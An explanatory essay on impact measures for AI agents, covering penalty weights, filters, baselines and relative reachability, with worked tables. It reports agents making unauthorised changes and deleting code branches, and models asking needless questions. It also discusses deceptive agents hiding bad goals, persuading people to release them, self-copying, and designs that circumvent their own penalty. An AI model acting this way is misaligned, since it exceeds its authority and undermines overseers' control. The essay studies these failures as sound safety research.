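# Impact measures for AI agents and the problem of making them lenient enough to permit useful action

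## What an impact measure is and what a strict one costs

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an AI agent's action or plan changes the world. Designers use the score to discourage large changes, either by subtracting it from the agent's reward or by blocking any action that scores too high. They hope to prevent side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. Researchers have proposed such measures since about 2015, and all along they have faced the same difficulty. A designer can nearly always make a measure look safe by setting it so strictly that the agent does nothing, but then the agent is useless. The hard part is finding a milder setting that stops harmful actions and still allows useful ones.

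An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world the agent can bring about, and the agent learns or calculates the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Engineers call this reinforcement learning. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward function has no effect on the agent's choices, which matters little in a board game but much more in a room full of other people's belongings.

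### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is a little quicker and the reward function has no term for the vase, so even a tiny gain in speed outweighs any damage to it.

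No designer can list in advance everything the robot might damage, so adding a term for the vase would still leave out things like electrical sockets and walls. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising change to the environment in general. They were optimistic for two reasons. First, very different jobs have similar side effects to avoid. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Second, random change tends to be for the worse, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves.

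*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same idea by splitting the ideal reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and the designer can usually write it down. The second covers how the agent should treat everything else, and the designer is likely to miss something there. A penalty on change is a coarse approximation of the second part.

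Today's agents, many of them language models with access to email or code, have the same fault as the robot. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of eleven such models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the models also commented on a linked internal ticket without being asked. Across all runs, 15.2% included a change the user had not authorised. Among runs that reached the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, but that includes ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. For clear requests alone, it was 4.1%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and an unrequested comment on a ticket is a minor error. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has logged a more serious case, in which an agent deleted remote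 code branches after misreading an instruction.

### Task reward minus weighted impact

Most proposals share one form, which Lindner and colleagues write as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d\big(s_t,\; b(s_0, s_{t-1}, t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified, mostly for the task. The function $b$ gives the baseline, the state impact is measured against, starting from either the initial state $s_0$ or the previous state $s_{t-1}$. The deviation measure $d$ calculates how far the actual state is from the baseline. The penalty weight λ sets how much each unit of measured impact counts against task reward, so a higher λ is stricter.

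The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues called this very naive, because an agent that loses reward for every departure from the starting state will also resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. A somewhat better baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. To make this comparison, designers usually give the agent a no-op, an action that does nothing, and most measures score it as zero impact. But doing nothing can also cause harm. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and Lindner and colleagues add the case of a car on a highway.

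Deviation measures vary more. A measure might count the objects that have moved, count the states the agent can no longer get back to, or, as in attainable utility preservation, track how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The choice matters a great deal because, at a fine enough level of detail, any action changes everything. As Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and nearly all of that rearrangement is of no interest to anyone.

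To see what λ does, suppose the robot earns 10 for the quick route through the vase and 9 for the slower route around it. Suppose also that the deviation measure gives the quick route an impact of 5 and the slower one an impact of 1, because it still moves the box.

| Robot's choice | Task reward | Measured impact | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | −40 |
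| Around the vase | 9 | 1 | 8.9 | 8 | −1 |
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1 the robot breaks the vase, at 1 it walks around it, and at 10 it stays where it is. Its behavior changes at λ = 0.25 and λ = 9. The usable range lies between them, where the agent does something useful and nothing harmful. In general, the agent chooses the no-op over an action once λ exceeds the action's extra reward divided by its measured impact. Useful actions nearly always change something, so a high enough λ stops the agent from acting, whether the measure is good or bad.

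This range is wide only because of the numbers chosen. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a reward for output and a penalty on the mass of waste released. Suppose one reaction yields output worth 10 and releases 2 tonnes of poison, while another yields 9 and releases 6 tonnes of harmless oxygen. The poisonous reaction beats the clean one at every λ, and above λ = 5 the plant shuts down. The usable range is empty because the penalty depends on the mass of the waste instead of whether it is poisonous, which is what people care about.

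Even a measure that counts the right thing can leave the range empty. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed penalties in deep learning generally and gives a small mathematical example that carries over to impact. Suppose $x$, which runs from 0 to π/2, is how much the agent does, $\cos x$ is the share of the task still undone, and $\sin x$ is the impact. If the designer tolerates an impact of at most 0.6, the best permitted choice leaves 0.8 of the task undone.

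With a penalty, the agent minimises $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$, which is 1 if it does nothing, λ if it goes all the way, and 0.8 + 0.6λ at the point the designer wants. That point beats doing nothing only if λ is below 1/3 and beats going all the way only if λ is above 2, so no λ makes the agent choose it. Instead, the agent goes all the way for any λ below 1 and does nothing for any λ above 1, and a designer who lowers the weight step by step gets no warning before the jump. This happens because the first 0.6 of impact yields only 0.2 of progress, and with a trade-off of this shape the weighted sum is always lowest at an extreme. Ramirez and colleagues add that checking a real problem for this shape would mean solving the constrained problem first.

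### Penalties and filters

An agent will accept a penalty if the task reward is high enough. At λ = 1, the robot walks around the vase. If its task rewards are multiplied by a hundred, the quick route totals 995 and the slower one 899, so the robot breaks the vase again, although λ is unchanged. For the same reason, Ramirez and colleagues think a fixed penalty is the wrong tool for a requirement that is supposed to be non-negotiable, since anyone can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, and the change looks like routine tuning.

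A filter checks each action the agent is about to take and replaces the ones it rejects, however much reward they would have earned. An impact filter might reject any action whose measured impact exceeds a fixed limit. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews filters used in robotics, where engineers treat certain failures, such as a drone falling out of the sky or a car leaving the highway, as unacceptable under any circumstances.

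Filters can also be too strict. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves will never drive into anything, but customers may not want it. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that couldn't find a safe moment to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. They say it is easy to find some set of states in which a robot is safe, but much harder to find one large enough for the robot to be useful. Their ideal is a "least-restrictive" filter, which starts from the largest set of states in which the robot can still keep itself safe and overrides only the actions that would take it outside that set. To build one, the engineer must first specify which states count as failures. This is manageable for a drone, but for the robot in the room it means listing the vases, sockets and walls, which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

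### False positives and false negatives

Both penalties and filters can err in two ways. They can block a harmless or useful action, which is a false positive, or let a harmful action through, which is a false negative. Making a given measure stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and making it more lenient does the opposite.

Medical testing involves a similar trade-off. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* discusses a prostate test in which doctors order a biopsy whenever a marker reaches a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.05 reduces missed cases from 20 to 4 per 1,000 men with the disease, but raises needless biopsies from 840 to 970 per 1,000 men without it. Doctors who biopsied everyone would miss no cases, just as a filter that blocks every action lets no harmful one through.

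Language-model agents show a similar trade-off. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a trial on 115 of the riskier tasks, in which agents were given an added instruction to stop and ask before sending any external message or changing anything the user had not named. With GPT-5.4, runs with unauthorised changes fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, and runs that reached the goal fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. With two other models, unauthorised changes fell by comparable amounts and success fell by 13 to 14 points. Success fell partly because nobody in the trial answered the agent's questions, as a real user could. But needless questions are also a drawback. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes of the eleven models, 5.5% of runs, and the highest rate of unnecessary questions, 17.3% on clear requests.

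In the same main test, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A difference in caution alone probably wouldn't produce so large a gap while leaving success rates nearly equal. More likely, GPT-5.4 is better at telling which changes the user wanted. An impact measure that distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones more accurately would likewise let its designer prevent harm while blocking less useful action.

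### Limiting impact without forbidding it

Impact measures are meant to limit an agent's side effects while still letting it do its task. Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent to prefer the least disruptive ways of reaching its goal, or to work within a limited "budget" of impact, and wrote that the idea was not to stop it from ever having an impact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the task done with a minimum footprint. In the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, that would mean broomsticks that fill the cauldron without repeatedly overfilling it. Yudkowsky also posed a test, which Naiff and Goel take up, of building an AI that places two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and does nothing else. An AI that takes no action would meet the last condition but fail to produce the strawberries.

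Any proposed measure therefore raises three questions. When the setting is so strict that the penalty dominates, does the agent do nothing, or does it do something worse than nothing? When the setting is lenient, which harmful actions does the measure still allow? And is there a usable range of settings between the two that is wide enough for a designer to find?

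## Turning the penalty down from its strictest setting

If a heavy penalty stops an agent from acting and a light one lets it do harm, the obvious way to find a setting in between is to start with a heavy penalty and reduce it gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) describe this procedure in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* and explain why they do not trust it. They were considering an AI much more capable than people, with a goal as ordinary as filtering spam from one email account, which it could also achieve by shutting down the internet. They hoped that if the AI had to leave the world almost as it found it, even a carelessly written goal would do little damage.

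### The world with the AI and the world without it

Armstrong and Levinstein use the familiar formula, task reward minus weighted impact, and write the weight as μ where most later authors write λ. They add that the task reward should have an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, so that it does not accept a large impact for the sake of a still larger reward.

The baseline is the world in which the AI never ran. To give that world a definite probability, the designers imagine sending the AI's start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its forecast for the world in which the signal arrived with its forecast for the world in which the gas blocked it. The designers can make a blockage as unlikely as they like, because the forecast of what follows a blockage does not depend on how often blockages happen. They would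 also seal the AI in a box so that outsiders cannot tell whether it is running, because people might react just to learning that it is, and their reaction would count as impact.

Deciding which differences between the two worlds matter is harder. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter changes sides, and a very close election goes the other way. The effect is large, but many minor events could have swung that election. Armstrong and Levinstein think such an effect should not count, so they measure impact by what the AI could have predicted.

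They also describe the world coarsely. The designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds in which all the variables have the same values count as the same world, wherever their atoms are. One version of the measure is

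$$\text{impact} = \max_{w}\,\big|\,P(V_w \mid \text{AI on}) - P(V_w \mid \text{AI never on})\,\big|$$

where $V_w$ is the full list of values in a possible world $w$. The impact is the largest gap between the two forecasts for any one such list. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates them. The designers must leave out anything tied directly to whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use, though the electricity use of the whole county would do.

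The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to any value, so the measure has to stop it before then. The formula can also give a tiny impact even when the two worlds have nothing in common. With so many variables, each complete list of values is extremely improbable, so the difference in any one list's probability between the two worlds can be tiny. If the world without the AI is equally likely to be any of a million lists, and the world with it any of a different million, the formula gives an impact of one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one option and say that softer versions could work as well.

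Another possible definition of low impact is undetectability: an AI has low impact if an observer decades later could not tell whether it had ever run. Similarly, if no trace remains of some inhabitant of nineteenth-century London, that person probably changed very little. An AI that had visibly helped anyone would be unlikely to pass this test.

### Lowering the weight until the AI acts

Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure begins with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing. The designers then gradually reduce the weight until the AI does something that increases its task reward.

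Their first objection is that nobody knows roughly where the right weight lies, so nobody knows how fast to approach it. The designers might turn the penalty down a million times while the AI still does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the safe settings and reach a dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about λ in reinforcement learning, and add that other common ways of tuning it can also skip the safe settings.

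The second objection, which Armstrong and Levinstein call the central failure, is that there may be no safe settings. Once people can see that the AI has done something, they will report and discuss it, and the news might affect AI research, economic policy or even philosophy. A capable AI can predict this, so it will assign a large impact to any visible action, however modest. Any penalty weight low enough to let it act may therefore also be low enough to let it do harm.

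The problem is not limited to publicity. Lindner and colleagues point to environments so sensitive that nearly every action changes what happens later. If ordinary movement has large consequences, the agent is penalized for it, and a designer who lowers λ enough to permit it may also permit real damage. Sensitivity to rare actions, such as firing an onboard weapon, hinders normal work much less. Lindner and colleagues also note that the problem grows with the agent's ability to predict. The agent is penalized for its breakfast service's effect on an election only if its model of the world is good enough to foresee that effect.

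Designers who reach a safe setting may still relax the penalty too far without noticing. Naiff and Goel point out that an action may have long-term effects that the agent foresees and its designers do not. The designers might see only that the agent is now doing its task.

### When a usable range exists

A small example shows both objections about λ. Suppose the agent can do nothing, follow a useful plan with a reward of 0.6 and an impact of 2, or follow a harmful plan with a reward of 1 and an impact of 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing when 0.6 − 2λ > 0, or λ < 0.3. It beats the harmful plan when 0.6 − 2λ > 1 − 10λ, or λ > 0.05. The agent therefore chooses the useful plan only when λ is between 0.05 and 0.3.

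Suppose the useful plan has an impact of 8 instead of 2, perhaps because people will talk about it. The table compares the two cases.

| λ | Harmful plan | Useful plan, impact 2 | Agent's choice | Useful plan, impact 8 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −3 | −0.2 | Nothing | −2.6 | Nothing |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | Useful plan | −1 | Nothing |
| 0.11 | −0.1 | 0.38 | Useful plan | −0.28 | Nothing |
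| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.42 | Useful plan | −0.12 | Harmful plan |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.52 | Harmful plan | 0.28 | Harmful plan |

In the second case the agent goes directly from doing nothing to doing harm at λ = 0.1, and changing λ in smaller steps would not help. The measure correctly ranks the harmful plan as having the greater impact, but that is not enough to prevent the jump.

To see what is enough, write $r_u$ and $i_u$ for the reward and impact of the useful plan, and $r_h$ and $i_h$ for those of the harmful plan, and assume the harmful plan has more of both. The agent chooses the useful plan when

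$$\frac{r_h - r_u}{i_h - i_u} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{r_u}{i_u}$$

Multiplying out the two ends shows that there is room between them exactly when

$$\frac{r_u}{i_u} > \frac{r_h}{i_h}$$

As λ falls, the plan with the most reward per unit of impact is the first to beat doing nothing. The useful plan therefore comes before the harmful one only if its ratio is higher. In the first case, the useful plan's ratio is 0.3 and the harmful plan's is 0.1. In the second, the ratios are 0.075 and 0.1, so the harmful plan comes first.

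An agent with thousands of possible plans behaves in the same way. As λ decreases, the agent first acts on the plan with the most reward per unit of impact, so its first action will be harmful if any harmful plan has a better ratio than every useful plan. A more capable agent can think of more plans, so a range of λ that was safe for its predecessor may not be safe for it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's limit on task reward has a second use under this condition, which requires the harmful plan's impact to exceed the useful plan's by a larger factor than its reward does. If the useful plan earns 0.6 and the harmful one earns 1, the impacts must differ by a factor of more than about 1.67, but impacts of 8 and 10 differ by a factor of only 1.25. If the task is easy enough for the useful plan to earn 0.95, the required factor drops to about 1.05, and the same impacts leave a usable range of penalty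 weights from 0.025 to about 0.119. Agents with modest goals that they can almost fully achieve are therefore easier to restrain this way than agents whose reward keeps growing with effort.

No limit on reward will fix a measure that gives every plan nearly the same impact. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, so that after a billion years the planets' orbits have shifted noticeably. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would add very little to that total. The useful plan and the catastrophic one then have almost equal impacts, so the catastrophic plan needs only slightly more reward to have the better ratio of reward to impact.

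Where a usable range exists, its width determines how small the steps must be. In the first case, a designer who subtracts a fixed amount from λ each time is sure to land in the range if the amount is less than 0.25. Dividing λ repeatedly is usually quicker. Because the top of the range is six times the bottom, dividing by any number smaller than six is also sure to land in it. Starting from λ = 1,000 and halving, the designer reaches a usable setting, 0.244, on the twelfth step.

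Halving fails if the useful plan has an impact of 5.9, because the agent then chooses that plan only when λ is between about 0.098 and 0.102. The thirteenth halving reduces λ to 0.122, and the agent does nothing. The fourteenth reduces it to 0.061, and the agent chooses the harmful plan. To be sure of landing in the range, the designer would have to reduce λ by no more than about 4% at a time, which takes 226 steps from the same starting point. But the designer would need to know the harmful plan's reward and impact to work out the 4% figure, and with that knowledge could probably have ruled the plan out directly.

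### Guaranteeing some room

Alex Turner, who devised attainable utility preservation and posts as TurnTrout, was more hopeful. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), he proves the same break-even rule for pairs of plans, then looks for a guarantee that does not depend on knowing every plan. The guarantee concerns what he calls a buffer, which is how much further the penalty can fall after a satisfactory plan has appeared before any catastrophic plan can replace it. In the first case above, the useful plan appears at λ = 0.3 and the harmful one at 0.05, so the penalty can fall by a factor of six.

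When rewards lie between 0 and 1, four numbers are enough to guarantee a buffer. Suppose the satisfactory plans earn between 0.4 and 0.7 and have an impact of at most 1, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. An agent still following a plan worth less than 0.4 could gain at least 0.3 by switching to the one worth 0.7, and this would add at most 1 to its impact. It will therefore have switched by the time the penalty weight λ falls to 0.3. Compared with a satisfactory plan, a catastrophe could earn at most 0.6 more but would have at least 9 more impact, so the agent won't choose one until λ is below about 0.067. The weight can fall by a factor of 4.5 between those two points, so a designer who halves it each time will find a satisfactory plan before a catastrophic one.

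The guarantee is about proportions and does not provide a starting value for λ. TurnTrout poses an exercise in which a team has proved it has a comfortable buffer and plans to begin at λ = 1, but nobody has shown that this value is strict enough to be safe. TurnTrout suggests working with 1/λ, which acts as an impact allowance. The team would start with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and increase it by the same amount each time.

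This largely answers the objection about sudden jumps, provided that catastrophes have far more impact than useful plans. With the rewards above, the calculation guarantees nothing unless they have more than three times as much. TurnTrout admits that any argument about this ratio will be informal, but thinks it will at least be about the right quantity. Armstrong and Levinstein's second objection gives a reason to doubt that the ratio is large enough. If the news that an AI has acted at all could change the course of history, even a useful plan may have more than a third of a catastrophe's impact, and the guarantee then fails.

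In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson preferred a fixed cap on impact. Hobson argued that a plan with an enormous impact could get past any penalty if its reward were even larger, and that such a plan would probably involve taking over the universe. TurnTrout replied that the reward has an upper limit, which rules out that plan.

In the small example, when the useful plan has an impact of 8 and the harmful one 10, a cap of 9 makes the agent choose the useful plan, which no λ can do. A cap can work whenever the harmful plan has the greater impact. When the impacts are 2 and 10, the cap can rise by a factor of five before the harmful plan becomes available, while the penalty can fall by a factor of six. TurnTrout favours penalties partly because they tend to keep catastrophes further away, as they do in this second case. But that advantage disappears when the harmful plan has only slightly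 more impact than the useful one, which is when a designer would need it most.

### Raising an impact budget

*Towards a new impact measure* (TurnTrout, 2018) suggested a practical version of this procedure two years earlier. The agent gets a budget of $N$ units of impact, where one unit is the impact of signalling a device to make a single paperclip. In case that action has an unusually large impact, the agent can instead use the smallest non-zero impact among fifty similar actions as the unit.

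The agent divides a plan's impact by the whole budget and subtracts the result from the plan's reward. With a budget of 20, a plan with as much impact as five paperclips loses 0.25. Since the reward is at most 1, any plan whose impact exceeds the budget scores less than doing nothing, so the agent never chooses it.

The designers start with a small impact budget, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the agent is useful. TurnTrout argues that this protects them even from an agent with bad goals. Such an agent might behave well for a while to avoid suspicion if it had a large budget, but with a small one it can do little damage whether or not it is pretending. The designers learn which new plans an increase allows only after they have granted it, so TurnTrout wants them to stop early.

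Abram Demski, a researcher who gave feedback on the post, objected that the scheme invites abuse by greedy people. The first case above shows how that might happen. The agent earns 0.6 at every setting from λ = 0.3 down to 0.05, so a designer who relaxes the penalty within that range sees no improvement and no harm. Anyone who wants more than 0.6 has a reason to keep relaxing the penalty, and the lack of harm so far makes another step seem safe, but the next improvement is the harmful plan.

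TurnTrout accepted the point but saw no reliable way to automatically find the lowest budget that was both workable and safe without building in judgements about what people value. He still thought raising a budget by hand was better than using a measure with no adjustable setting, because nobody would know in advance how much impact such a measure allowed. Researchers have since built agents that adjust λ themselves.

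Competition makes it harder to raise the budget slowly. A developer who raises it one unit at a time and tests the agent after each increase spends time and computing power that a less careful rival saves. If each setting requires retraining, 226 small steps take far more of both than a dozen large ones. And if several developers have equally powerful agents, all of them can suffer the consequences when one raises its budget too far or abandons the measure, even if the rest are patient.

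### Leaving the wanted effect out of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein looked for a way to get useful work from the AI without lowering the penalty's weight much. Designers cannot list every harmful effect they want to avoid, but they usually know which good effect they want, so they can keep the penalty heavy and exempt that one effect.

The simplest exemption is for the AI's own message. Suppose doctors want a recipe for a drug. They install a backup device that prints random text if the AI never starts, so there is a tiny chance that the same recipe appears without the AI. The AI then compares the world in which it wrote the recipe with a world in which the device happened to print the same recipe. The effects of people reading the recipe occur in both worlds, so the AI receives no penalty for them. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, that happens only in the world where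 the AI ran, so it receives the full penalty.

The exemption covers the message whatever it contains. A recipe for a poison, or a letter that persuades its readers to release the AI, has no more measured impact than a recipe for a cure. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and describe the method as a way to block the AI's other routes of influence, which leaves only the message as a danger.

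Armstrong and Levinstein's second exemption, which they call a "probability pump", depends on how things turn out. Suppose the owners want the AI to choose one stock out of a thousand. If the AI never starts, a backup chooses one at random. The owners promise to announce success if the chosen stock outperforms all the others, which a random choice does one time in a thousand. The AI has to keep the world close to one in which the owners made that announcement after a lucky random choice. It can therefore raise the chance of picking the winner from one in a thousand towards certainty, but it gains nothing by rigging the market, because the market isn't rigged in the world it has to stay close to.

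The AI's goal must not be to produce the announcement, because it could forge one. The announcement only identifies the worlds used for comparison, which contain no AI to forge it. Success by luck must also not be too rare, or false announcements will outnumber true ones in worlds without the AI. Suppose a randomly chosen molecule cures a disease once in a million tries, while a drug trial wrongly reports a cure once in ten thousand. About 100 of every 101 announcements would then be mistakes, and the penalty would favour a world in which the drug does not work. The method suits problems that people could have solved by luck, but someone who needs a powerful AI probably has a harder one.

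For bigger tasks, Armstrong and Levinstein divide the work between two AIs. In their example, a laser can deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth if it is aimed correctly. One low-impact AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each considers only the worlds in which the other never started. In those worlds the laser misses whatever Alice does, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact, and she gives it. Bob gives his for the same reason. Because both are in fact running, the laser hits, and together they have an enormous impact that neither is penalized for. The penalty still deters Alice from trying to escape, because that would change the world even if Bob were switched off.

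The arrangement works only for tasks whose halves are useless on their own, and only while neither AI finds out about the other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to act as though the other were switched off even when it could see that the other was on. Armstrong and Levinstein say the robots' behaviour would then become undefined.

Even when isolated from each other, the AIs could satisfy their instructions in the wrong way. *High impact from low impact continued* calls this a critical flaw in the design. Instead of sending the coordinate, Alice could build a robot that sends it if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice's penalty restrains the robot only if Bob is off. Since Bob is almost certainly on, the penalty almost certainly won't restrain the robot.

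Vanessa Kosoy raised a different doubt in a comment on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people already have an exact mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the calculation to a system that only does mathematics, and they don't need Alice and Bob. If the AIs must work out the physics themselves, a "correct" coordinate might work through a mechanism nobody intended. The design is most useful somewhere between these two cases, and it is not obvious how many real tasks fall there.

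Two AIs that ignore each other can also have a large combined impact that nobody wants. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a series of AIs might together change the world a great deal even if each has little effect alone. They propose making every AI indifferent to whether the others exist. That removes any reason to conspire, but it doesn't rule out a large combined impact, since Alice and Bob are already indifferent to each other and still move an asteroid together.

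Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each such AI learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", from the worlds in which the other is off, so that the AIs can work in the open. A second agent would then apply those concepts in the world where both are on. But many concepts fit the first set of worlds equally well, including "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". This is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the evidence alone which word will apply to emeralds examined after that date.

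People reject "grue" because it seems artificial, but turning that reaction into a rule for an AI is hard. Armstrong's *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* tries to do this by using only variables that depend little on whether the AI is on. It also excludes any variable whose natural parts depend more strongly on whether the AI is on, because a designer could otherwise choose an average that conceals the nuclear war. Someone must still specify which parts are natural.

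## Relative reachability: how the point of comparison decides what is blocked

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure requires someone to choose a list of variables. In June 2018, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It avoided the list by measuring which situations an agent could still bring about. A 2019 revision compared several baselines and deviation measures in grid worlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares.

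An impact measure should be lenient enough to let a robot make an omelette. Breaking an egg is irreversible, so a filter that always keeps the starting state within reach would forbid the omelette however large the reward. A penalty could allow it, but the penalty must not be the same however much irreversible damage the robot does. If it is, a robot that has broken one egg has no further reason to avoid smashing the plates. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect".

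### Counting the states within reach

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. When it is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. When it is 1, distance doesn't matter, and in a deterministic environment every state has a reachability of either 1 or 0.

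The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; b_t)$, which is how hard it is to get from the current state $s_t$ to the baseline state $b_t$. Relative reachability looks at every state in the world instead:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $|S|$ states. The loss for each state $s$ is its reachability from the baseline minus its reachability from the current state, or zero if that difference is negative.

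A room with two vases has four states. The table shows which states the agent can still reach as it breaks the vases, assuming no discounting and a baseline in which both vases are intact.

| | Nothing broken | First vase broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach "both intact" | Yes | No | No |
| Can reach "only first broken" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can reach "only second broken" | Yes | No | No |
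| Can reach "both broken" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreachability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Under the unreachability measure, breaking the first vase already incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking the second adds nothing. Under relative reachability, breaking the second vase adds a further 0.25 to the penalty.

That protection fades quickly, however. In a room with many vases, each breakage halves the number of states still within reach, so the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001. If a task requires breaking nine vases and a shortcut would break a tenth, a λ large enough to deter the shortcut also heavily penalizes the nine necessary breakages. If each breakage is penalized once, the task must be worth about a thousand times as much as the shortcut for any λ to permit the task and prevent the shortcut. Krakovna and colleagues suggest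 giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

### The sushi belt

Both formulas need a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline, a choice Amodei and colleagues had called very naive. They built a grid world in which a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions. A hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the run, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or takes it off the belt on the way.

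Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability penalizes this loss as if the agent had destroyed the sushi itself, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

Adjusting λ cannot prevent the interference. Both routes earn a reward of 50 and the one that interferes has less measured impact, so the agent prefers it at every λ above zero. Even the largest λ doesn't make standing still attractive, because the person then eats the sushi and the penalty rises anyway. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300, and even the best scored 0 on a scale where 0 is interference and 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and mostly left the sushi alone.

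If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start, the person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined when an agent has an incentive to interfere. The agent has one if, with the task reward removed and only the reward or penalty for side effects left, any behaviour does better than the default, such as standing still.

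Chance complicates the comparison. Suppose a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should let that happen when the person comes and leave the vase alone the other nine times. To do so, it has to know what would have happened on this occasion, not on average. A simulator can compute this by replaying the same random numbers with the agent standing still, but Krakovna and colleagues could not say how to do this outside a simulation.

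### The vase belt

The do-nothing baseline also produces a false positive. In a second grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the run lasts 20 steps. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized for having rescued it on every remaining step. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

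A measure of lost options can penalise a rescue because it discounts states that take more steps to reach. In the baseline world the vase is already broken, whereas an agent with an intact vase would need a few steps to break it, so the broken-vase states are slightly less reachable than they would have been. Without the discount, this small penalty disappears and the agent leaves the vase in safety. If the designer penalises gains in reachability as well as losses, the penalty returns and the agent offsets the rescue again.

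No value of λ helps here either. The agent earns the 50 only once, so after the rescue it scores better by putting the vase back on the belt if λ is positive at all. If λ is high enough to cancel the 50, the agent never touches the vase, which then breaks anyway. In both belt examples, the problem is the designer's choice of comparison point, and λ only sets how much the comparison counts.

### Comparing one action at a time

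In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt.

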